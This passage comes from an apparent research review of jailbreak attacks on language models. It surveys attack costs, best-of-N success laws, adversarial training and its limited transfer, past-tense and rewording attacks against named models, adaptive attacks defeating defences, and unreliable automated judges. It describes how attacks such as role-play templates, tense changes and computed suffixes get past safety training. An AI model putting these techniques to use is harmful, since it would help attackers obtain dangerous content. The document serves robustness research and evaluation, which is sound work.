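| Attack | Cost to 50% risk, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost to 50% risk, 7 billion parameters | Success after ten steps, smaller model | Success after ten steps, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
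| Rewording by a language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The larger model costs 20 times as much to break as the smaller one by gradient search, but less than 3 times as much with template prompts, such as those that ask the chatbot to play a role. An attacker who can choose will use the templates, so the first ratio is weak evidence of the model's safety.

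The factor of 20 also partly reflects the larger model's size. That model has 14 times as many parameters, so by the 2*NL* rule each run takes 14 times as much compute. An attack that needed the same number of steps would therefore take up to 14 times as much compute. The drop in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to fool.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more resistant to rewording but less resistant to gradient search. The success rate of rewording fell from 98% to 75%, and the compute it needed to reach 50% risk rose from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations. The success rate of templates barely changed, from 86% to 83%. The success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%, and the compute it needed to reach 50% risk fell from infinite to 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues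 attribute the gradient search result to the training data, which consisted of natural-language attacks, whereas gradient search finds strings unlike anything in that data.

Later training can also undo earlier protection. In the Tulu 3 family, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, templates needed 52.4 trillion operations to reach 50% risk after the first stage of instruction training, 40.9 trillion after training on human preferences, and 25.7 trillion after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The work factor measured after the first stage was therefore about twice that of the finished model.

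The cost also depends on the kind of harm the attacker wants. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, it varied about fivefold and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime. A single average over all harmful requests does not show this variation.

Counting operations leaves out human skill, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts its testers' hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's work, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

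The expert time needed to jailbreak a model varies as much as the computation does. According to Davies, some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others' took about five hours. For other kinds of harmful content, the testers might need only 10 minutes. A model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the gains in resistance to companies' deliberate investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse.

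### A limit on the number of tries

The simplest measure of the attacker's effort is the number of tries. Attacks succeed much less often on some requests than on others, so a single probability of success per try cannot describe them all.

In Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, each request has its own probability of success per try, θ. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is

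$$\frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B*(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. When α is small, many requests have a θ close to 0.

A request with probability θ survives *N* independent tries with probability (1 − θ)<sup>*N*</sup>. Let *F(N)* be the expected share of requests that are still unbroken after *N* tries. It is the average of this survival probability over the beta distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)<sup>*N*</sup> simply raises the exponent of (1 − θ) by *N*, so the product has the same form with β + *N* in place of β. Added up over all values of θ, it gives the ratio of the two constants:

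$$F(N)=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation is good once *N* is reasonably large. The attack success rate, 1 − *F(N)*, therefore approaches 1 as a power law, and α determines how fast.

With α = 1 and β = 99, the formula reduces to *F(N)* = 99/(99 + *N*), and the average chance of success on one try is 1%. Half of the requests remain unbroken after 99 tries, and a tenth after 891. If every request had a chance of exactly 1%, only about 37% would survive 99 tries and about one in 8,000 would survive 891. The difference comes from the hard requests. After *N* tries, the survivors are mostly requests with a θ below about 1/*N*, and under the beta distribution the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>.

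Feng and colleagues tested the law on 159 harmful requests with twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They recorded 10,000 tries per request and used samples of 100 to predict success after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, while a simple method that treats each request's observed success rate as exact was off by 12.04 points. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations.

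The ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write jailbreak strings did better on a single try than an attack that scrambles letters and capitals at random. By 15 tries the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had broken about 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. This happened because the random attack gains more from additional tries. Ten times as many tries reduce the share of unbroken requests by 57% for the random attack (fitted α = 0.37) and by 31% for the trained model (fitted α = 0.16).

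Instead of fixing the number of tries, a tester can ask how many an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues define Budget@τ as the predicted number of tries at which the attack success rate reaches τ, so Budget@90% is the number that breaks nine requests in ten. Given a measured rate after *n* tries, the power law yields

$$N_\tau\approx n\left(\frac{F(n)}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 tries, the unbroken share, *F*(100), is 0.4. Reaching 90% means dividing that share by 4, which takes 400 tries in total with α = 1, 1,600 with α = 0.5 and 25,600 with α = 0.25. A smaller α therefore means more tries, although Feng and colleagues state the opposite in their comment on the formula. In one test with the random attack on Llama 3.1, the formula predicted 466 tries for 95% success, and the attack took 484.

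The law implies that every request can eventually be broken, but Feng and colleagues add that some may be unbreakable, for example because a filter blocks them every time. If a share π of requests is unbreakable, the success rate levels off at 1 − π, and Budget@τ is infinite for any τ above that level.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. Biroli borrows a model from physics, in which a particle escapes from a trap by jumping over a barrier. For each request and each random alteration of its wording, the chance of a harmful answer is

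$$p=e^{-a-h/T}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more. The barrier *a* belongs to the request and stays fixed, while *h* is a random barrier that changes with each alteration. *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the chatbot's answers are. Averaging over the alterations gives each request an effective barrier *E*, and a try succeeds with probability *e*<sup>−*E*</sup>. The values of *E* follow roughly a bell curve. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their mean was 4.40 and their spread 1.76. A typical request therefore fell about once in 80 tries, and one that was two spreads harder fell about once in 2,750.

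A bell curve of barriers contains far fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a beta distribution does. The unbroken share therefore shrinks faster and faster, and the exponent that Feng and colleagues treat as fixed rises with the number of tries. Biroli measured it rising from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. Both accounts were tested on predicting the share of requests still unbroken after as many as 10,000 tries, using data from up to 100. Biroli's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the beta account's were off by 1.7 on one and almost 2 on the other.

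Consistent with the other study, Feng and colleagues noticed that their remaining errors were mostly underestimates of the attacker's success, as one would expect if the exponent keeps rising. A company that used their formula for a very large number of tries would probably overstate its protection.

Biroli's evidence also has limits. The main experiments added noise to the prompts' embeddings, which requires a copy of the model, though Biroli reports in an appendix that the structure also holds for changes to the prompts' characters. All the models were small (3 to 9 billion parameters). The results use only 400 requests, so the end of the curve depends on the hardest one. Once all the others have been broken, the unbroken share shrinks exponentially, and Biroli attributes an exponential pattern reported by other researchers to this effect.

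Judges are a further problem, because their errors add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, after 1,000 tries per request it will have counted 63% of requests as broken even if the chatbot never said anything harmful. Human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's positive verdicts on one of Biroli's models, and with 79% of a stricter judge's. The law had the same shape with both judges, but the number of tries needed differed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent a small Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. All 50 succeeded at least once when success was judged by searching for refusal phrases, but only half did when a language model was the judge.

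### Objections to a limit on cost

Stating the attacker's budget would make many robustness claims comparable. For example, two papers could each report 5% success for an attacker limited to 100 tries and a quadrillion operations per request. The objections are that such a figure might not stay true and might not measure what matters.

The cost of an attack falls over time as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve. Cheaper hardware is easier to allow for than better methods, because a count of operations doesn't depend on the machine and can be converted to current prices. In the tests of Boreiko and colleagues, random search succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 28% for gradient search, and needed less computation. A work factor based on gradient search would have become obsolete as soon as someone tried random search.

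Cryptographers face the same risk, but they can add a large safety margin with little effort. Each extra letter in a password multiplies the guesses by 26 and takes the user one more keystroke. Nobody has found a comparably easy way to protect chatbots. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, a model 14 times as large cost less than 3 times as much to break with templates. Defenders improve too, as the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours shows, at least for the few kinds of misuse that companies have invested in. Because attacks and defenses both improve, a cost figure needs a date and a list of the attacks behind it.

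Another objection is that one attacker can do the work and everyone else can copy it. If an expert takes seven hours to find a universal jailbreak and 100 people use it, that is about four minutes of work per user. Unlike a stolen password, which usually opens one account, a universal jailbreak works for anyone who reads it. Attackers can also do the heavy computation on a small model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues computed strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and sent them to an 8-billion-parameter model, 15% of the requests succeeded. More computation on the small model didn't raise this rate much.

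A tester can account for this by separating the cost of finding a prompt from the cost of using it, as *AdversariaLLM* does. A company that runs its own chatbot can block a jailbreak once it becomes public, so the next attacker has to bear the cost of finding a new one. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot repair it this way, because old copies remain in use. Davies reports that these models are also about 15 times easier to jailbreak.

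Repeated tries are harder to share than a prompt, and a company can count them. If it suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker who needs 484 tries has to open 25 accounts. This protection depends on how well the company can notice suspicious requests and link accounts belonging to the same person.

The most serious objection is that a measured cost, unlike a certificate, covers only the attacks that someone tried, so it cannot guarantee anything about the worst case. The measured figure is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. For the Qwen3 model before its extra safety training, the cost to 50% risk was infinite for gradient search but only 21.2 trillion operations for templates, so testing gradient search alone would have been misleading. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks adapted to a defence, which would probably lower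 their figures. A 50% threshold also gives little information about the easiest requests, and an attacker may need only one of those.

Supporters of cost limits can answer that worst-case security is not available, since AISI's testers have broken every system they examined. A company still has to decide whether its likely attackers can afford an attack, and a measured cost helps with that decision even if it is an overestimate. This argument works for fraud or spam, where attackers give up when an attack costs more than it earns. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and a well-funded group might accept almost any cost.

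A bound on fluency avoids part of this objection because it defines an exact set of texts, so one can ask about the worst text in that set. The results so far are discouraging, since the set of texts below the threshold of 38,276 contains jailbreaks for most of the harmful requests that Boreiko and colleagues tried. They offer no certificate of robustness for any smaller set.

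## Does robustness to a limited set of attacks carry over to others?

A certified radius does not guarantee robustness to larger changes, and a real attacker can use attacks outside the set that a developer trained or tested against. The value of working on robustness to a limited set of attacks therefore depends on how far progress carries over to other attacks.

Defenders of training a model against one limited kind of attack predict that the model will also resist attacks it was not trained on, and that more of this training will bring more resistance. Critics predict that the gain will be limited to attacks similar to those used in training. They expect attackers to switch to other kinds of attack, so that the share of requests for which at least one kind succeeds will hardly change.

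Most of the evidence suggests that robustness carries over to longer attacks of the same kind, but not to different kinds of attack. For example, a model trained against attacks that add 20 tokens may also resist attacks that add 120, but still fail when an attacker rewords the request.

Results on images support the critics. Models trained within a norm bound failed on images with changes of colour or weather, and on images with a small patch of arbitrary pixels. These changes all fall outside the bound, since fog changes most pixels by more than 8/255 and a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. The failures therefore do not contradict any proven claim, but they disappointed researchers who had hoped for more general robustness.

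### Longer attacks of the same kind

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five open models to refuse harmful requests followed by a string of tokens found by gradient search. Each training run used strings of one fixed length between 5 and 50 tokens. The researchers then attacked the models with strings of 5 to 120 tokens.

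Training on 20 tokens lowered the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Fu and colleagues had predicted from a proof about a much simplified network that protection would depend on the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where the two *M*s are the lengths of the strings in the attack and in training. A lower ratio means better protection. For training on 20 tokens and an attack of 120, it is 10.95/20, or about 0.55. If the attacker makes the string four times as long, the developer only has to double the training length to keep the ratio the same. When the test used the same search method as the training, the ratio and the success rate had a correlation above 0.7 on all five models. With two other search methods the relation appeared on only some models, and two more almost never succeeded after the training, which left little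 to correlate.

Protection carries over to larger changes of the same kind, and training on smaller changes takes less computation. Training one of the models on 20 tokens took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

Even moving the added text makes an attack harder to resist. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger models kept more of their protection than smaller ones when the attacker put the added text in a different place, but that no model kept its protection when the added text came before the original text instead of after it.

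Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that add no computed string. One is PAIR, which keeps rewording the request in response to refusals. The other wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. The table gives the success rates on 100 requests.

| Length of training strings (tokens) | Rewording, Vicuna | Rewording, Qwen2.5 | Nested fiction, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 84% | 71% | 76% |
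| 5 | 53% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 48% | 17% | 15% |
| 20 | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 30 | 50% | 19% | 0% |
| 40 | 44% | 24% | 0% |
| 50 | 55% | 26% | 0% |

Training on five-token strings considerably reduced the success of rewording, which supports the view that robustness carries over. But strings ten times as long brought no further gain, and they should have helped more if resistance to strings were what protects against rewording. A simpler explanation is that any training on refusals makes a model more likely to refuse harmful topics. Fu and colleagues did not train a copy on harmful requests without strings, which would have tested this.

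### Training on points that are not text

Searching for strings of tokens is slow, so other researchers attack the embeddings, where a norm bound makes sense. InfoBERT's definition also limits how far each embedding may move, but only allows moves from one real word to another. In embedding-space training, the attack can move an embedding to any point within the bound, and most of these points correspond to no text.

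Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the attack move each token's embedding by at most 5–10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. In ten steps, the attack looks for the shift δ that makes a harmful answer *ŷ* to a request *x* as likely as possible. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

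$$\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

averaged over the training data. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes a refusal *y* more likely, and the third keeps the model giving good answers *y<sub>u</sub>* to ordinary requests *x<sub>u</sub>*. One training step took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for an earlier method called R2D2, which searches for real strings of tokens.

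Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against attacks that are not text and then tested them against three text attacks, which is a strict test of carry-over. The training made all their models more robust on average to the text attacks, but rewording still often succeeded against two of them. To check that the attacks in training were responsible, they trained one model with a variant of the procedure that had no attacks, and its robustness did not improve. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to computed strings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported significance level implies only four data points, all from versions of one model.

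They themselves noticed that the models had learned to react to the form of the usual training requests, which are orders such as "Tell me a story". R2D2 in particular refused the harmless order "Tell me a story" but complied when the user began with "Could you please", and the same change in wording worked for harmful requests. Two requests that differ only in politeness mean almost the same thing, so this is a failure at a very small distance by any measure based on meaning.

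Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why training against changes to embeddings protects against text attacks. For a simplified one-layer network, they prove an upper limit on the error under attack, which falls as the radius of the embedding changes used in training grows. The attacker in the theorem also makes norm-bounded changes, but at an earlier stage of the network. The proof therefore covers attacks at a different stage from the training changes, but not attacks that reword the text.

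Their experiments give defenders better support. Training on embeddings lowered the success rate of rewording attacks on all six of their models, for example from 46.2% to 15.2% on a Qwen2.5 model. The loss in answer quality varied greatly. A language model acting as judge preferred the Qwen model's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before training and 77% after. For Mistral, another open model, the success rate of rewording attacks fell from 56.0% to 12.2%, but the preference for its answers fell from 91% to 16%. A model whose ordinary answers are that poor may resist attacks partly because it is no longer useful.

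Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network, to the hidden states, the numbers a model passes from one layer to the next. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes, the attack may shift the embeddings and the states at layers 8, 16 and 24 by a distance of less than 6.0. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced the method for language models with the explicit aim of making robustness carry over to other attacks, since a developer cannot list every attack in advance. A later version, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), directs the shifts towards particular harmful answers.

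These bounds describe a real threat from someone with a copy of an open model, who can feed it embeddings directly without writing any text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* proposes such attacks as a threat model for open models. Users of a company's chatbot can only send text, so robustness within these bounds protects against them only if it carries over to text attacks.

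### Attacks of a different kind

*MixAT* (2025) retests several of these methods on seven kinds of request, from plain harmful questions to adaptive rewording, and counts how many of 40 harmful requests succeed in at least one of these forms. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests were chosen because they look harmful at first.

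| Training | Computed strings | Persuasive rewording, one try | Adaptive rewording | At least one of seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 70.0% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Shifted embeddings | 5.0% | 30.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Shifted hidden states | 27.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 67.5% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
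| Persuasive rewordings with shifted embeddings | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 40.4% |

Training on shifted embeddings reduced successful attacks by 93% for computed strings but only 12% for adaptive rewording. Training on rewordings alone had almost no effect on computed strings. These two rows are the clearest evidence for the critics, because each method protected well against attacks like its training examples, but an attacker could get around it by switching to the other kind of attack.

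The result in the last row is somewhat favorable to the defenders. MixAT trains on persuasive rewordings of requests whose embeddings have also been shifted. The resulting model resisted adaptive rewording, which its training did not include, far better than models trained on either the rewordings or the embedding shifts alone. So robustness carries over further when training covers more kinds of change. But this model also refused about 60% of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Some of its robustness must therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind, which protects against any attack, whether or not training covered it.

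Results for a single method also vary between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that adaptive rewording succeeded on 10% of requests against their embedding-trained Zephyr model and on 40% against R2D2, which is built on the same family. In *MixAT* the order is reversed, with 42.5% for the embedding-trained model and 7.5% for R2D2. Each study used only 40 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Differences in set-up are a more likely cause, because a rewording attack's success depends heavily on the model that writes the rewordings and on its budget.

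Later work has not settled the question. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the training examples that the model handles worst. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, and the setting that controls the weighting is 1, the second counts *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about seven times, as much as the first. This cut the average attack success rate on Mistral from 10.00% to 5.62%. However, the test covered only direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, and two automatic attacks, and left out adaptive rewording, the most successful attack against embedding-trained models in *MixAT*.

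### Requests in the past tense

The simplest example of robustness failing to carry over is in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024). They had a language model rewrite each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and counted the attack on a request as successful if any version got a harmful answer.

| Model (2024) | Plain request | Past tense, up to 20 tries |
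|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% |
| R2D2, trained against computed strings | 23% | 98% |

Repeated tries explain only part of the rise, since a single try already succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. A stricter judge lowered the 88% figure to 65%. Future-tense versions worked less well on most models, including GPT-4o (61%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5%). The models had apparently learned to treat questions about the past as harmless.

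R2D2 is the important case in the dispute over whether robustness carries over to other attacks. *MixAT* reports that computed strings, the attack R2D2 was trained against, never succeeded against it on 40 requests. Changing the tense of the request succeeded on 98 of 100. The study has no matching result for the same model without adversarial training, so the training may have helped a little against tense changes, but R2D2 still had hardly any protection against them.

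The gap is easy to close once a developer knows about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but wrong refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up 2%, the attack's success rate fell to 24% and wrong refusals rose to 6%. Training on one kind of rewording thus carries over to new requests of that kind.

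Newer models show the same pattern, with better protection against a known attack but not against a new one. Under the stricter judge, computed strings from another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the past tense, the new attack, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

### Three Claude models in 2026

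The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested much stronger ones from Anthropic. The study dates from June 2026, and Franco later added a third model. An automated attacker worked through 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful.

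| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasive rewording, one try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive rewording | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| The two rewording attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of rewording attacks that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fixed disguises include encodings, simple ciphers and ready-made role-play frames. Franco tried six per request and counted each attempt separately, which gives lower success rates than counting per request. But even if every success had been on a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. Encodings hardly ever worked, though they change nearly every character of a text and so produce a large edit distance. Fluent rewordings, which a person would consider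 much closer to the original, worked far more often.

Across the models in the table, which are listed in order of release, robustness to rewording first improved and then got worse. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasive rewording rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while the success rate of adaptive rewording on requests that endanger children fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Progress on one kind of attack or harm therefore did not reliably predict progress on another.

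The ranking of the three models is tentative. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model than the other two, which may have inflated the success rates against it. If an attack counts as successful when only one or two judges agree, Opus 4.8 is the weakest model. Fable 5 is the strongest under every rule, but it gave no answer to nearly half of the attacks. Among the attacks that got an answer, adaptive rewording succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.13%) and Fable 5 (9.74%). The success rates for persuasive rewording still differed, at 3.07% for Opus 4.8, 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1.

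The study also gives only indirect evidence on whether robustness carries over, because Franco did not know which attacks Anthropic had trained against. Franco infers that safety training has fixed the well-known weaknesses that disguises exploit. If so, the model's other weaknesses remained despite those fixes.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would train several copies of one model. One copy would learn to refuse plain harmful requests, with no attacks in its training. The others would train against embedding shifts or computed strings at four or five increasing strengths. Before attacking the copies, the researchers would adjust them all to answer the same share of harmless requests that look harmful, so that no copy could appear more robust just by refusing more.

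A team that took no part in the training would then attack all the copies with kinds of attack left out of the training, such as adaptive rewording and changes of tense. The team would have the same budget for each copy and could adapt its attacks to each one. The results would have to include the success rate of each kind of attack and the share of requests for which at least one kind succeeded. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 40 requests, which could hide a real gain, and 2.5 points with 400.

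If the defenders are right, success rates for the omitted attacks will fall steadily as the training gets stronger. If the critics are right, they will stay near those of the copy trained without attacks, much as the success rates of rewording attacks on Vicuna stopped falling once the training strings were longer than a few tokens. The researchers should repeat the test at several model sizes, because *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* suggests that protection carries over somewhat better in larger models.

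The team would also have to decide in advance which attacks count as different in kind. If persuasive and adaptive rewording are one kind, the success of *MixAT* against adaptive rewording is carry-over within that kind. If they are two, it is the best evidence the defenders have of carry-over between kinds. There is no agreed measure of distance between attacks either, so the team should publish every attack text and let readers group them differently.

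Existing studies have used parts of this design. Xhonneux and colleagues trained one copy without attacks, Fu and colleagues varied the strength of the training, and *MixAT* counts the requests for which at least one attack succeeds. No study seems to have combined all three while holding wrong refusals constant.

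## Can a claim be tested when attacks and success are loosely defined?

Any experiment on whether robustness carries over needs reliable success rates. Researchers who measure attacks by the number of edits argue that testers can check a claim only if it specifies which inputs it covers. Researchers who let the attacker write anything reply that testers can still try to break a system and report how often they succeeded. How much such a report establishes depends on whether a proof also sets an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed, and on who decides what counts as a success.

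### Bounds from above and below

Suppose a developer claims that an image classifier withstands every change of up to 8/255, and two teams test it on 100 pictures that it labels correctly. The first team looks for attacks and finds a permitted change that alters the label for 30 of the pictures, so the classifier's robustness is at most 70%. The second team looks for certificates and proves for 55 pictures that no permitted change can alter the label, so its robustness is at least 55%. The true figure is therefore between 55% and 70%, and a better attack or proof may settle the other 15 pictures.

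This two-sided test needs a fixed perturbation set. If the attacker may submit any text, the first team can work as before, because each working jailbreak still counts against the model. But the second team would have to prove that no text produces harmful output. Nobody has done this for a useful chatbot, though it is easy for a program that refuses every request. The proven minimum is therefore 0%, and only the maximum is informative. It falls whenever someone finds a better attack.

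Chen and colleagues, who derive certificates from the overlap between randomly altered texts, also measured this maximum for several defences. Using full copies of three open chatbots and their defences, they searched for strings of tokens to add to 50 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that the defended chatbots still refused.

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
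| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Protective text in the prompt (three methods) | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random token swaps | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Random character changes (SmoothLLM) | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The fixed defences, which treat a given text the same way every time, had almost no robustness left. A weaker attack would have hidden this. In separate tests on Llama 3 with the perplexity filter, a search that ignored the filter succeeded on 8.0% of requests, which would have suggested 92% robustness. A search against the model and filter together succeeded on 88.0%, and on 99.3% with up to five times as many steps. A version that also used gradients succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

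Chen and colleagues attribute the 62–88% for the randomised defences to the random alterations obstructing the search, not to strength. The same candidate string can get a different score each time, which makes it hard for the search to detect whether replacing a token helped. They also base this view on their point that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request safe.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Chen and colleagues did not find the missing attacks, and a string that withdraws a request would not obtain harmful output. Their certificates don't settle the question either, since the average radius for added text was only about six tokens for the one detector already described. On this evidence, the true robustness of the randomised defences against 20 added tokens could be close to zero or close to the measured figures.

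Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. A figure for a single known attack is even weaker evidence of robustness. After the US government's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks the disputed technique "in over 99% of cases", but an attacker who knows about the classifier can try another technique.

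### Judges that miscount

Even the maximum is reliable only if the successes it counts are real. If a judge wrongly calls a chatbot's answer harmful, the attack gives no bound on robustness. Chen and colleagues used a judge that searches answers for the wording of a refusal, so their 0% means that the systems stopped refusing, but some of the answers may have been useless.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared two kinds of automatic judge with human majority votes on 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

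Suppose three models label the same 200 answers, 100 of which are harmful. At Gao's rates, the classifier would flag about 117 of the 200, an attack success rate of 58%. A chat model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.65 would flag 72, or 36%. One with the same precision and a recall of 0.06 would flag 7, or about 3%.

Some of the disagreement is over definitions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that different evaluators define a successful jailbreak differently. It compares six widely used evaluators on two collections of human-labelled answers, running the same general-purpose model inside every evaluator that needs one so that differences in the results come from the method.

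A constant error would at least leave comparisons intact, but judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *u* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate is

$$r=t\,a+u\,(1-a)$$

In their example, half of the answers from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second if the judge flags 90% of the harmful and 30% of the harmless answers from the first, but 76% and 16% of those from the second. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

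Someone who knows *t* and *u* can reverse the error by solving for the true rate:

$$a=\frac{r-u}{t-u}$$

For the first system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. But the two rates have to come from human labels for that system and attack, which few papers report. The correction is also unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance. If *t* is 0.55 and *u* is 0.45, the judge's expected rate lies between 45% and 55% whatever the true rate is.

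*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that this can happen in practice. It compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from five attacks on four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, one judge was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to plain harmful requests. Moving the threshold for a "harmful" verdict did not help much.

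The answers were unusually hard to judge, because people labelled only those that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out the many obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. The near-chance figures therefore apply to flagged answers rather than to ordinary output, but flagged answers are the ones that count as successes in a paper's success rate.

Such mistakes favour attacks that make many tries. On a small Gemma model, a method that randomly alters each request and keeps the most harmful-looking answer had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

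Using several judges does not necessarily fix this. On some kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on cases where all the other judges had erred. Requiring at least four of five judges to agree, as Franco did for the Claude models, therefore gives less protection than it seems to, though Franco's judges came from different companies and may share fewer mistakes.

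### Defences that share the judge's blind spots

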